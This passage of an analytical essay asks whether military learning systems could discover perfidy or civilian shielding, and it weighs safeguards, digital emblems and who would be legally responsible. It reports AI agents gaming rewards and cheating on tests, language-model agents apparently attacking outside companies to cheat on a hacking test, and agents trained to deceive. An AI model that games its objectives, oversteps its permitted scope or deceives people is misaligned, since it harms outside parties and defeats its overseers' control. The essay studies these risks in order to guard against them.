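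More specific prohibitions sometimes work better, but not always. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings. In one, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, and explicitly telling it not to do this cut the rate of the behavior to nearly zero. Telling models not to hard-code answers to programming tests, which is just as specific, had a much smaller effect.

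Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also caution that people who deploy a model would not usually know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such precise instructions. The same difficulty arises with perfidy, because Article 37 gives examples but forbids a whole kind of conduct, including forms nobody has listed.

Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI language-model agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The tests measured hacking skills, so the agents were expected to break into systems, but not those of outside companies. The incident is better evidence than any of the games that an optimizing system can cross a real boundary to raise a score, but it did not involve an enemy who trusted a legal protection.

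### Memorable examples and missing denominators

An agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is more memorable than the many agents that finish the race. Krakovna and colleagues called specification gaming common after collecting about 60 examples, but they gave no rate. Sixty examples would be a rate of 10% if they came from 600 training runs, but 0.01% if they came from 600,000. Nobody knows the number of runs, because researchers seldom report that they looked for exploits and found none.

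*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a newer collection, has the same limitation. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. It mostly excludes staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, which makes the anecdotes more convincing because the researchers involved were usually studying something else. But Dharna, Lu and colleagues chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection cannot establish their claim that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace".

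Exploits can also be missing from the record because nobody detected or published them. METR used two methods to look for reward hacking in the same set of runs. Together they found five cases, but one method missed two of them and the other missed one. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates. Military developers have further reasons not to publish what their agents find.

The collected examples can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often to expect it. Even a rare behaviour could matter in weapons. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a policy that uses a forbidden tactic. If testers miss the tactic and an army installs that policy in 1,000 drones, all 1,000 will have it.

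### What the published rates measure

A few studies count runs both with and without exploits. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had experts label 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes from arcade games, simulated robots and other environments. The experts found reward hacking in 21.3% of the episodes and rated fewer than 4% of those cases critical.

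That figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers built three of their 15 environments to provoke such behaviour, and their definition is broad enough to cover a navigation agent that takes inefficient routes. Only about 40% of the cases, or 8.5% of all episodes, were specification gaming in their narrower sense. Elsewhere the paper describes the same 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, which is another reason for caution.

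Rates for language models vary even more. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models realistic tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Deception rates in the game studies also range widely, from under 1% of CICERO's messages to nearly all of some models' announcements. Applying any of these figures to weapons makes little sense, and no comparable rate for a military agent seems to be public.

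Comparisons between similar models are more useful than the absolute rates because they can show what makes exploits more likely. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning. These percentages fit 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. However, the models' later training also differed in other ways.

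Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that cheating increased by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough in harder tasks to cheat. However, Rogero describes the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often as mixed.

Thaman also found that some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, much as box surfing appeared only after the hiders had blocked the easier route. A weapon's clean record on easy test missions would therefore be weak evidence about how it would behave on difficult ones. In the same study, simple changes to close off shortcuts cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models less successful at the tasks. Removing the shortcuts that designers can foresee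 seems to work better than a general instruction not to cheat.

### Military simulators and cheaper training

The first argument for transfer from games to weapons is that military researchers also train agents by reinforcement learning in simulators. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained fighter-jet agents in one simulated world and moved them to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool, where people can fight against them. One of their aims is to explore new tactics. Their agents moved only from one simulator to another, but the flights of the X-62A show that learned policies can also control a real aircraft.

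Training has also become cheaper. AlphaStar trained on 384 of Google's specialized chips for 44 days, according to Fortune, or about 16,900 chip-days. Ataraxos needed about 130 processor-days and the Generals.io agent 28. Those games are simpler and the processors newer, so this comparison exaggerates how much cheaper training has become. A fairer comparison is between two agents that play Stratego. Ataraxos cost less than 1% of what its developers estimate DeepNash would.

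When training takes little compute, a developer can run many experiments with different rewards and starting conditions. If each run had a 1% chance of producing a particular exploit, 100 independent runs would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. The developer might discard a policy that uses the exploit or select it because it wins most often.

### StarCraft II after Silver's remark

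Military researchers were using StarCraft II soon after David Silver said in 2019 that AlphaStar had no immediate, direct military application because the game was science fiction. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes TigerClaw, a StarCraft II scenario in which a brigade-scale force attacks. Its developers chose game units that could approximate real ones, "even if crudely", and connected the game to reinforcement-learning software.

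US Army experts devised the scenario, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024). *COA-GPT* (2024) used it to test a tool that drafts military plans. Modified Siege Tanks from the game represented Abrams tanks, and the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy.

Silver's remark holds up if it applies only to AlphaStar, because these projects adapted the game and not DeepMind's agent. But the game's science-fiction setting was a smaller obstacle than he implied. Researchers could relabel the units and change their speed, range and damage. Making the resulting battle realistic is harder, and beating the game's built-in AI is poor evidence that a plan would work against an enemy who adapts.

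TigerClaw also resembles the toy game with two gates. The attackers have to cross a dry riverbed at one of two viable points, so an agent could gain from a feint towards one of them, which would be a lawful ruse. The forces in the published descriptions are tanks, infantry, artillery, aircraft and scouts, with no medics or civilians, so making the units more military did not by itself give the agent a protected status to abuse.

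### Reasons for doubting transfer

Writers who warn about specification gaming in weapons still rely on invented examples. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and then attacks construction sites and fireworks. This could happen if designers chose such a poor measure and let the system pick targets by sound, but no one has observed it.

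Games also differ from war in ways that make learning easier. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) points out that battlefields are not closed systems with settled rules. He uses this, together with reward hacking, to argue against giving weapons to systems trained by reinforcement learning. An open world probably contains more loopholes than a game, but data from real battles is sparse, and a system cannot practise a trick millions of times in combat.

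A trick that works in a simulator may also fail in the field. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, stress that AI systems often perform much worse in conditions unlike those of their training. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is a serious danger, but it is different from learned deception, such as faking a surrender. A weapon that shoots a surrendering soldier because it cannot recognize raised hands has made an unlawful attack by mistake.

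Many military systems can take too few actions to invent a tactic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Lancet, a Russian drone that reportedly identifies a target and crashes into it. It could not learn to feign surrender, because it has no actions it could use to do so. They also list Hivemind, Shield AI's software for coordinating drone swarms. A system that positions many drones can take more actions, which gives it more ways to find unexpected tactics, such as having drones wait where civilians would deter an attack.

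Human review is a further barrier. When a tool like COA-GPT drafts a plan, an officer who reads "approach under a white flag" can reject it. That check works only for tactics that are visible in the plan and slow enough to review. An officer could approve a drone's route without noticing that every waiting point is beside a school, and nobody could review 50 control decisions a second.

Doubts about whether the game results apply to military systems are therefore strongest for a single-purpose munition, or for a tool that has a person check every proposal it makes. They are much weaker for a system that trains in a detailed simulator, chooses its own positions and signals, and acts faster than its operators can follow.

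## How a military system could learn perfidy or shielding

A system that trains in a detailed simulator and chooses its own positions and signals would still learn a forbidden tactic only if five conditions held together:

1. *Reward.* The mission objective favours the result that the tactic produces.
2. *Action.* The system can do something that signals protected status, or borrows it from people nearby.
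3. *Enemy.* The simulated enemy holds fire when it sees that status.
4. *Discovery.* Exploration or prior knowledge leads the system to try the tactic.
5. *Constraint.* No effective safeguard removes the tactic or makes it cost more than it gains.

If any of these conditions fails, training will not strengthen the tactic. Language models are a partial exception, since a model might produce a false surrender based on text it was trained on, even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

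Suppose the designers of the raider at the two gates add a white flag and a guard who respects it, and the raider gets in 70% of the time with the flag and 50% without it. Training will strengthen flag-waving just as it strengthened switching gates. No published experiment seems to have put a military agent in a world that meets all five conditions, so the case for learned perfidy rests on separate pieces of evidence and on arithmetic.

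### Rewards and available actions

Almost any mission objective can reward perfidy or shielding, because a system that earns reward for surviving, reaching a place or destroying a target does better when the enemy holds fire. This is true even if the designers never mentioned white flags or hospitals. Deducting points for civilian casualties would not remove the incentive, because a false surrender need not hurt any civilians. Much of the harm comes later, when nobody believes soldiers who sincerely surrender, and a simulated mission will usually have ended by then.

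Many systems fail the action condition. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) describes learning agents for what its developers hope will become a faithful military simulation. In the more advanced version, a single agent can move and shoot, and it observes seven numbers: its own position, its opponent's position, the position of the nearest bullet, and how many bullets the opponent has in play. Nothing in the simulation could represent a medic or a flag, so training there could not produce perfidy.

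A system could learn perfidy without having an action labelled "feign surrender". It might control a vehicle's movements, its radio messages, the identity it presents on a network, or only where it waits. Any of these can lead an enemy to infer protected status, and a designer who thinks of them as movement or communication may not notice. OpenAI's researchers similarly let their hiders push things without expecting them to push the frozen seekers into a corner.

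### Why a law-abiding enemy makes perfidy pay

Perfidy is useful only against an enemy that does what the law requires. If the simulated enemy shoots at everything, a system gains nothing by raising a false white flag. Developers have good reasons to simulate a law-abiding enemy. A weapon can learn to spare medics only if the simulation includes them, and a realistic opponent from a disciplined army would spare them too. The same features that teach a system to respect protected status therefore also allow it to learn that faking that status is useful.

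Leaving those features out would create a different problem, because testers need a law-abiding enemy to find out whether the agent abuses the enemy's restraint. If an agent never raises a false flag against an enemy who would ignore it, testers still don't know how it would treat an enemy who would hold fire.

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe the same difficulty for weapons already in use in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published on Articles of War, a law blog at the US military academy at West Point. In their hypothetical case, uncrewed vehicles pose electronically as a medical convoy. The defender's surveillance system classifies the convoy as protected, the weapons system withholds fire, and the convoy releases armed drones that kill people. They call the result a "compliance paradox", because the more faithfully an army builds its systems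 to respect protected status, the more an enemy can gain by faking it.

White and colleagues point out that an opponent can map and probe the behaviour of a system that applies a rule consistently. They limit their argument to deception that humans plan and exclude tactics that a system discovers by itself, but the paradox also applies to training. A scripted enemy that honours every sign is completely consistent, and a learning agent can probe it millions of times.

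They also revise the doubt in Velenczei's earlier article about whether anyone can deceive a machine in the legal sense. They now propose a functional test based on whether the false sign caused the enemy's system to withhold an attack as the law would require. By that test, deliberately fooling a machine in order to kill people is already perfidy, whether or not the machine believes anything.

A test that finds no perfidy against one simulated enemy is weak evidence of how a system would behave against another. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports tests of software agents that defend a computer network. Every defender's average score dropped significantly against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The tests did not involve protected status, but a tester looking for perfidy would have the same reason to vary the enemy.

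### Finding the tactic

An untrained agent can find a simple tactic by chance. Suppose a false surrender takes four particular actions in a row, and the agent picks each of them one time in 20. It will perform the whole sequence about once in 160,000 attempts. A fast simulator could run that many in hours or days, but no army could stage them in the field. A sequence of eight such actions would take about 26 billion attempts, so an agent would probably never complete it by chance unless some earlier steps also earned reward.

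Prior knowledge shortens a system's search for tactics such as perfidy or shielding. That knowledge can come from the text a language model was trained on or from records of past operations, which may include abuses that people committed.

The best experimental evidence on discovery comes from researchers who set out to train deception. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced a game called Rescue the General. Australia's Department of Defence and its Office of National Intelligence helped fund the work. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green lumberjack harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to.

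The researchers trained four groups of agents on the game's ordinary rewards. In four more, red also received a bonus for misleading others about its team. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (how likely red is to take this action) / (how likely the observer thinks the action is, given its current beliefs).

Suppose an observer gives a red player a 20% chance of being red. The player takes an action that red would choose 60% of the time and the other teams 10% of the time. The observer expected that action with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 3. The observer's suspicion triples to 60%, and red loses about 1.1 points. If red instead takes an action that it would choose 10% of the time and the others 60%, ρ is 0.2. Suspicion falls to 4%, and red gains about 1.6 points. The researchers scaled the bonus down so that it supplied roughly a quarter of red's reward.

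Red learned to collect the bonus. Blue players who trained against deceptive opponents gave other players' true teams an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.71 otherwise. A blue player who ignored the game and went only by the size of each team would have averaged 0.66, so watching a deceptive red left blue worse informed than not watching at all. The effect on winning was much smaller. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still lost most of its games.

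Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though the researchers had designed the game to make deception useful. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was worth less to red than they had expected, or that an effective version was too hard to learn. The poker and Stratego programs learned to bluff without any such bonus, but this result shows that an agent may not learn deception even when its objective would reward it.

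The green player, who had no deception bonus either, began by behaving honestly but unexpectedly became steadily more deceptive. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green had to disguise itself to survive. If they are right, red's disguise harmed a neutral party, as civilians are harmed when fighters dress like them. However, the researchers did not test this explanation. The game also gives green no protected status, and the published rewards do not penalize blue for shooting a lumberjack.

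Armies can have lawful reasons to fund such work, since they use lawful ruses and need to recognize the enemy's. But a bonus for misleading others about one's role does not distinguish ruses from perfidy. In a game with medics, an agent could earn the bonus as easily by pretending to be a medic as by hiding its rank.

### A network defender that poses as the Red Cross

In Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, describe the most detailed published scenario of a machine discovering a forbidden deception. IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war. The scenario involves an autonomous cyber-defence agent, software that detects attacks on a military network and chooses the response. They picked it partly because lawyers have treated purely defensive software as uncontroversial.

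Kwik and Wiese consider an agent whose goal is to minimize the number of successful attacks. Such agents can commonly deploy decoys, including systems that resemble someone else's. The opponent in their argument obeys the law and does not attack the International Committee of the Red Cross. The agent could discover the advantage of imitating Red Cross systems from historical data showing that attackers target them less often, or from the many web pages that describe the organization as protected. If nobody has ruled out this disguise, Kwik and Wiese consider the rest "mathematically straightforward".

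This is an argument rather than an experiment, because they did not build or train such an agent. The Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where Kwik works, published a summary titled *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025). It goes too far in presenting the scenario as "a logical outcome of how current AI learns", because that is true only where all the conditions hold.

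The step from historical data is the most doubtful. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* quotes Stéphane Duguin, who runs a foundation that works on cyber threats, calling humanitarian organizations "easy targets". In 2022 attackers reached Red Cross servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people. An agent that learned from records like these might conclude that a humanitarian disguise attracts attacks. It would conclude that the disguise deters them only if its data came mainly from law-abiding opponents, or if its simulator contained one.

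Some research agents also struggle with much simpler tasks. In *The MAL Simulator*, the best defender averaged about −6,000 points without false alerts. When the false-alert rate was 1%, the active defenders averaged between about −60,000 and −62,000, while an agent that did nothing averaged −81,000. An agent built on a large language model is more likely to fit the scenario, since its training data probably included text about the emblem.

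If the scenario did occur, the agent's operators could not excuse it by saying they never foresaw it. Kwik and Wiese argue that the ban on misusing the Red Cross emblem is absolute, unlike the ban on perfidy, so it does not require an intention to deceive. It would not matter whether the disguise fooled a person or a program. They are less certain about what counts as an emblem online, where a false identity might consist of a domain name, an address or other data with no visible red cross.

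The law treats similar disguises differently. By one analysis, an agent that disguised a military network as an ordinary civilian one for purely defensive purposes would probably be acting lawfully, as with camouflage. Disguising it as an enemy network is lawful on a narrow reading of the treaty and unlawful on a broad one. An optimizer cannot account for these distinctions unless its designers build them into its actions, reward or constraints.

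### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest constraint is a penalty, and the flag-waving raider shows how large it needs to be. The numbers are illustrative. The flag raises the raider's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of G = 0.2. A scoring program detects the misuse with probability d = 0.1 and deducts K points when it does. Misuse pays as long as

G > dK.

With these numbers, K must exceed 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 to deter the raider. Since a win is worth 1 point, the penalty has to be more than twice the value of a win. Disqualification would not be enough, because it would cancel only one in ten of the raider's dishonest wins. That would reduce its success rate from 0.70 to 0.63, which is still higher than the 0.50 it would get by playing honestly.

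Better detection reduces the penalty required. K needs to exceed only 0.4 if the program catches half of the cases, and only 0.2 if it catches all of them. A simulator can in principle detect every misuse its designers have described, because it has a complete record of what happened. Detection is poor for misuses the designers did not think of, which a learning agent may find.

Abuse of a protective sign is also hard to detect on a real battlefield. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a proposal for a sign that autonomous weapons could read, points out that a drone may spare a target because of an emblem without its operators learning that the emblem was there. If they did learn of it, they might struggle to tell whether it was genuine. A developer who trained a system on records of real operations would therefore find many successful uses of a sign and few confirmed abuses.

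Making K very large also causes a problem, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the scoring program wrongly flags 1% of genuine medical evacuations and K is 20. The system then loses an average of 0.2 points per genuine evacuation, so if it also controls ambulances, it might learn to leave the wounded where they are.

### When the enemy stops honouring the sign

The enemy so far has honoured every flag, however often the raider abused it. A real enemy would learn. Let q be the share of signs that are false, H the cost to the enemy of attacking a genuine case, and L its loss from sparing a false one. Attacking everyone who shows the sign costs an average of (1 − q)H per case, and sparing everyone costs qL. The enemy does better by attacking once qL exceeds (1 − q)H, which happens when

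q > H / (H + L).

The table shows how many false ambulances a calculating enemy would tolerate if 20 genuine ones are in the area. The number is 20 × H / L.

| Cost of attacking a genuine case | Share of false signs at which the enemy stops honouring them | False ambulances tolerated alongside 20 genuine ones |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 0% | 0 |
| H is a quarter of L | 20% | 5 |
| H equals L | 50% | 20 |
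| H is nine times L | 90% | 180 |

An enemy that cares a great deal about sparing medics will tolerate a lot of abuse of the protective sign. Against such an enemy, a learning agent could keep increasing its use of the false sign until the share of false signs approached the threshold, much as a poker program settles on a rate of bluffing. The enemy's adaptation therefore limits perfidy but does not eliminate it. Once the share passes the threshold, the enemy attacks the 20 genuine ambulances too and kills the people in them. The agent's reward does not count those deaths unless someone designs it to.

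The threshold predicts behaviour but does not justify it, because the law does not let an army fire on genuine medical units on the basis of this calculation. Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues (2026) make a similar prediction in *Digital Emblems*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They are designing a protective sign for computer networks, and they assume that attackers will respect it only if confident that targets cannot fake protection.

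In self-play, designers choose H, perhaps without realizing it. If both sides earn reward only for winning, attacking a medic carries no penalty, so H is 0 and the simulated enemy learns to ignore the sign as soon as false ones appear. Perfidy then disappears from training, which may look like good behaviour. The system could rediscover the tactic if it kept learning in a war against soldiers who do hold fire.

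### Positions near civilians

Shielding is easier to learn than perfidy because it needs no false sign. Almost any mobile system can choose where to wait, so it meets the action condition without special equipment. It can also discover shielding easily, because a system that tries random positions in a town will often end up near civilians.

Suppose a missile launcher survives the day 60% of the time in open country and 90% of the time beside a school, because the simulated enemy will not risk hitting the school. A reward for survival then favours placing the launcher beside the school. Adding a penalty for civilian casualties may not change this, because nobody at the school gets hurt as long as the enemy holds fire. The designers would have to penalize putting civilians at risk, even when no harm follows.

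An enemy can learn to distrust false flags, but learning to recognize shielding does not defeat it, because the civilians are really there. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on measures that defenders take against military AI, points out that the attacker's legal duties also remain in force. A law-abiding attacker must still take the civilians into account, so shielding can keep working.

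Shielding has limited value because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but does not forbid every attack near civilians. If the enemy in a simulator never fired near civilians, shielding would look more effective than it is, and training would reinforce it more strongly.

Placing a launcher near a school counts as shielding only if the purpose is to protect the launcher from attack, and the position may instead offer a good road or a clear view. A learned policy has no stated purpose to examine, but an experiment could provide evidence of one. Researchers could train one agent against an enemy that avoids harming civilians and another against an enemy that disregards civilian harm, with everything else the same. If only the first agent places launchers beside schools, the enemy's restraint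 explains its choice. If both do, the road or the view is the likelier reason. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

### Masks, penalties and limits on violations

Stratego programs use an action mask to exclude illegal moves. Such a mask is the most reliable safeguard against a tactic that consists of one recognizable action with no lawful use. If a system can never display a certain emblem, it cannot learn to misuse it, however much that would help it.

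Masks fail when designers leave out an action that should be blocked, or when a series of permitted actions adds up to a forbidden signal. They also fail when an action is lawful in some situations and unlawful in others. A system that manages both ambulances and armed vehicles needs the medical emblem for the ambulances, so its mask has to depend on what each vehicle is really carrying. A mask against shielding that kept launchers a fixed distance from schools would have the same weakness as the 200-metre rule for hospitals. It also would not protect a group of refugees missing from the system's map.

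Kwik and Wiese propose something similar for cyber-defence agents. Humans would train the agent further to limit which signs, domains and addresses it may imitate, while leaving it free to invent other defences. They acknowledge that this is difficult to combine with reinforcement learning, because the agent can observe and do so many things. Limits learned from examples are also weaker than a mask, since the agent may misjudge a case unlike any it has seen.

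A scoring program can evaluate results, so penalties can cover more than a list of forbidden actions. But they deter only if the designers correctly estimate the gain and the chance of detection, and the gain may be larger in a new situation. In the raider's case, a penalty of 3 is enough when the flag adds 0.2 to the chance of winning, but not when the raider is so badly outmatched that the flag adds 0.4.

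Constrained optimization avoids having to guess the penalty. The designers set a limit on expected violations, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ ε.

One common method penalizes each violation and adjusts the penalty automatically. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is well below it. If the flag becomes more valuable during training, the penalty rises to match.

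The limit ε applies to an average, such as one violation per 100 missions, so the best policy will use the allowed violations where they gain the most, probably in the hardest and most important battles. The program also counts only the violations it detects. If it detects 10% of them, one counted violation per 100 missions could mean ten real ones.

Setting ε to zero matches what the law demands, but testers cannot verify by sampling that the true violation rate is zero. If they run 1,000 simulated missions and see no violations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, or about 30 violations over 10,000 real missions. Masks do not depend on sampling in this way, so a careful designer would mask every forbidden action that can be listed and use penalties or limits for the rest.

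### Emblems that an enemy can check

All of these safeguards depend on the developer's willingness to use them. An authenticated emblem instead helps the enemy tell a genuine sign from a false one. If a false sign no longer makes the enemy hold fire, G falls towards zero, and the agent gains little from using one even without a penalty.

The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem for computer networks. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, it settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, after nearly four years of consultations. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes the emblem as a digitally signed statement that a particular network service is protected under the law of war. An authority such as a state can sign a second statement confirming that the organization that issued the emblem has the right to do so. Anyone planning an attack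 can check both signatures. Kwik and Wiese think it extremely unlikely that a cyber-defence agent could forge them.

A valid signature shows who issued the emblem, but not whether the issuer is honest. Linker requires issuers to mark only services that are unambiguously protected, but checking the signature cannot reveal whether a hospital's server also carries military traffic. A state that wanted to cheat could authorize a false emblem itself, and a battlefield optimizer with access to genuine credentials could issue one without forging a signature.

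Signing keys can also be stolen, so *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), the July revision of the IETF draft, requires a way to deal with stolen keys, for instance by cancelling them or letting them expire quickly. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) raises a related concern about earlier designs, in which the emblem is a fixed piece of data that can be separated from the device it is supposed to authenticate. The paper proposes that the device generate a fresh proof each time.

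A genuine emblem could even give an optimizer a new advantage. Attackers are supposed to check for an emblem before they strike, so a defender who could see the check would know that an attack might be coming. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore want checks to be undetectable. They also want an emblem's owner to be able to remove it, because displaying it can attract attackers who do not respect it.

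Authentication cannot eliminate the gain from false signs, because the law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem. Duguin warns that some organizations may lack the money or skills to adopt the digital emblem. An enemy that respected only authenticated signs would be safe from fakes but would attack those organizations. It should also spare unmarked hospitals, but then a system that only looks like a hospital can still deceive it.

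The digital emblem is also still a prototype. The Red Cross presented it in July 2026, and Swissinfo reports that testing and refining it will take several years. The existing rules against abuse would not fully apply to it until states added it to the treaties. A technical report by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is due in January 2028, according to the agency's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

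The current plans cover online services. They do not help a wounded soldier or someone with raised hands, who has no signature that a weapon could check. They would not prevent shielding either, since the enemy already knows the school is real.

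## Who answers for a forbidden tactic that a weapon discovers

Suppose the safeguards fail, and an uncrewed armoured vehicle learns in a simulator that enemy soldiers come into the open if it stops, lowers its gun and broadcasts a message of surrender. In its first real battle, it does this and shoots three soldiers dead. The engineers had rewarded it only for winning, the testers had never seen the tactic, and the commander had no particular reason to expect it. It is hard to say who should answer for the false surrender.

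### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrong for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this basis for responsibility, because their behaviour comes partly from experience and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. Society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

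The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in a war, and considered three candidates. The programmers cannot predict or control what an independent system will choose, and they may have warned the buyer of the risk. The commander deploys the weapon but does not make its choices. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

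His main example was an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The vehicle that pretends to surrender is a harder case. The bombed soldiers had legal protection, so killing them by any means was wrong. The vehicle's victims were enemy soldiers it could lawfully have shot from a distance, so the only wrong was the trick. If nobody intended the trick, there may be no other offence to charge anyone with.

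A weapon also needs time and freedom to use a trick like this. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) distinguishes weapons on a "tight" leash from those on a "long" one by how much they can do independently between release and impact. A homing missile has one task and a few seconds to do it, while the vehicle may have hours. Sparrow also connects the dispute over responsibility to whether such a system is a weapon or a platform. If the vehicle is a weapon, the obvious person to question is whoever launched it, but if it is a platform, like a tank, it lacks the crew who would normally answer for its tactics.

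### Replies to the argument

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly. Engineers build products to a tolerance, meaning an accepted rate of failure. A wrongful death may be nobody's fault if the weapon stays within a fair tolerance, but if it fails more often, the people who designed, approved or deployed it are responsible.

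This works better for a faulty sensor than for a learned tactic. Faulty sensors fail more or less at random, but a policy that has learned to fake surrender will do so whenever it gives an advantage, and so will every vehicle running that policy. A fleet could complete months of missions without a violation and then commit hundreds in its first battle against soldiers who accept surrenders. A count of wrongful deaths would also miss much of the harm. As Sparrow points out, accepting surrender saves lives on the winning side too, so more people on both sides will die if soldiers stop trusting it.

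In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that commanders lack control. He argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command, even though the weapon makes its own choices. In the example, the commander decided whether the vehicle fought, and the false surrender would not have happened without that decision. But this reply doesn't address the commander's best defence, which is ignorance, because a person can control whether something happens without knowing what it will involve.

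In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts, including explaining what happened and correcting what went wrong. People can do both after a machine causes harm. The vehicle's developers can explain why the reward favoured a false surrender and can retrain or scrap the system. The dead soldiers' families may reasonably feel that explanation and correction are not enough.

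These replies do show that the gap is smaller than it first appears. People chose the reward, built the simulated enemy, selected the trained policy and approved its use. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies and the best performer wins by feigning surrender. If the developer sees this and selects it anyway, the developer has knowingly adopted a tactic that the machine discovered. If the developer looks only at the win rates, nobody has knowingly adopted the tactic, but the developer has skipped an obvious check. The gap is widest where people looked carefully and still missed the tactic.

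### How much anyone could have foreseen

A developer who trains a weapon to win can read about hiders that pushed frozen opponents into a corner, and about language-model agents that attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on a test. These documented cases weaken the excuse that nobody imagined an optimizer would look for a forbidden route, and they make a failure to test for one look careless.

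But foreseeing that some exploit may occur is different from foreseeing a particular one. Suppose the engineers list 20 forbidden tactics and give each an independent 2% chance of emerging. The chance that at least one emerges is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

They should therefore take seriously a one-in-three risk of some forbidden tactic, even though they consider a false surrender very unlikely.

Civil courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a paraffin lamp near an open manhole, and a boy was burned when it fell in and exploded. Britain's House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamp there, even though the explosion was not. A court that reasoned this way about the vehicle could ask whether abuse of surrender was foreseeable, not whether anyone had predicted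 the lowered gun and the radio message.

Criminal law often requires more. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person normally has to mean to cause a result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court has interpreted this as near certainty, and a one-in-three risk is far below that. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I accepts a lower standard for that treaty's most serious violations. It interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, meaning that a person accepts a possible result, but not ordinary negligence. Engineers who recorded the 33% risk and carried on might be reckless, but a charge of perfidy would still require an intent to betray.

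Developers and commanders can also come to foresee specific tactics. Kwik and Wiese described in Articles of War how a cyber-defence agent could learn to pose as the Red Cross, and anyone who has since built such an agent would struggle to call that tactic unimaginable. Experience in battle is even stronger evidence of foresight. A commander who reads the vehicle's log, sees why the enemy soldiers came into the open and sends the vehicle out again unchanged has chosen the tactic.

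The speed of that discovery matters because one policy can control a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each fight once a day and feign surrender in 1% of fights. If nobody reads the logs for a week, the fleet will feign surrender about 70 times before anyone knows enough to be held responsible for any that follow.

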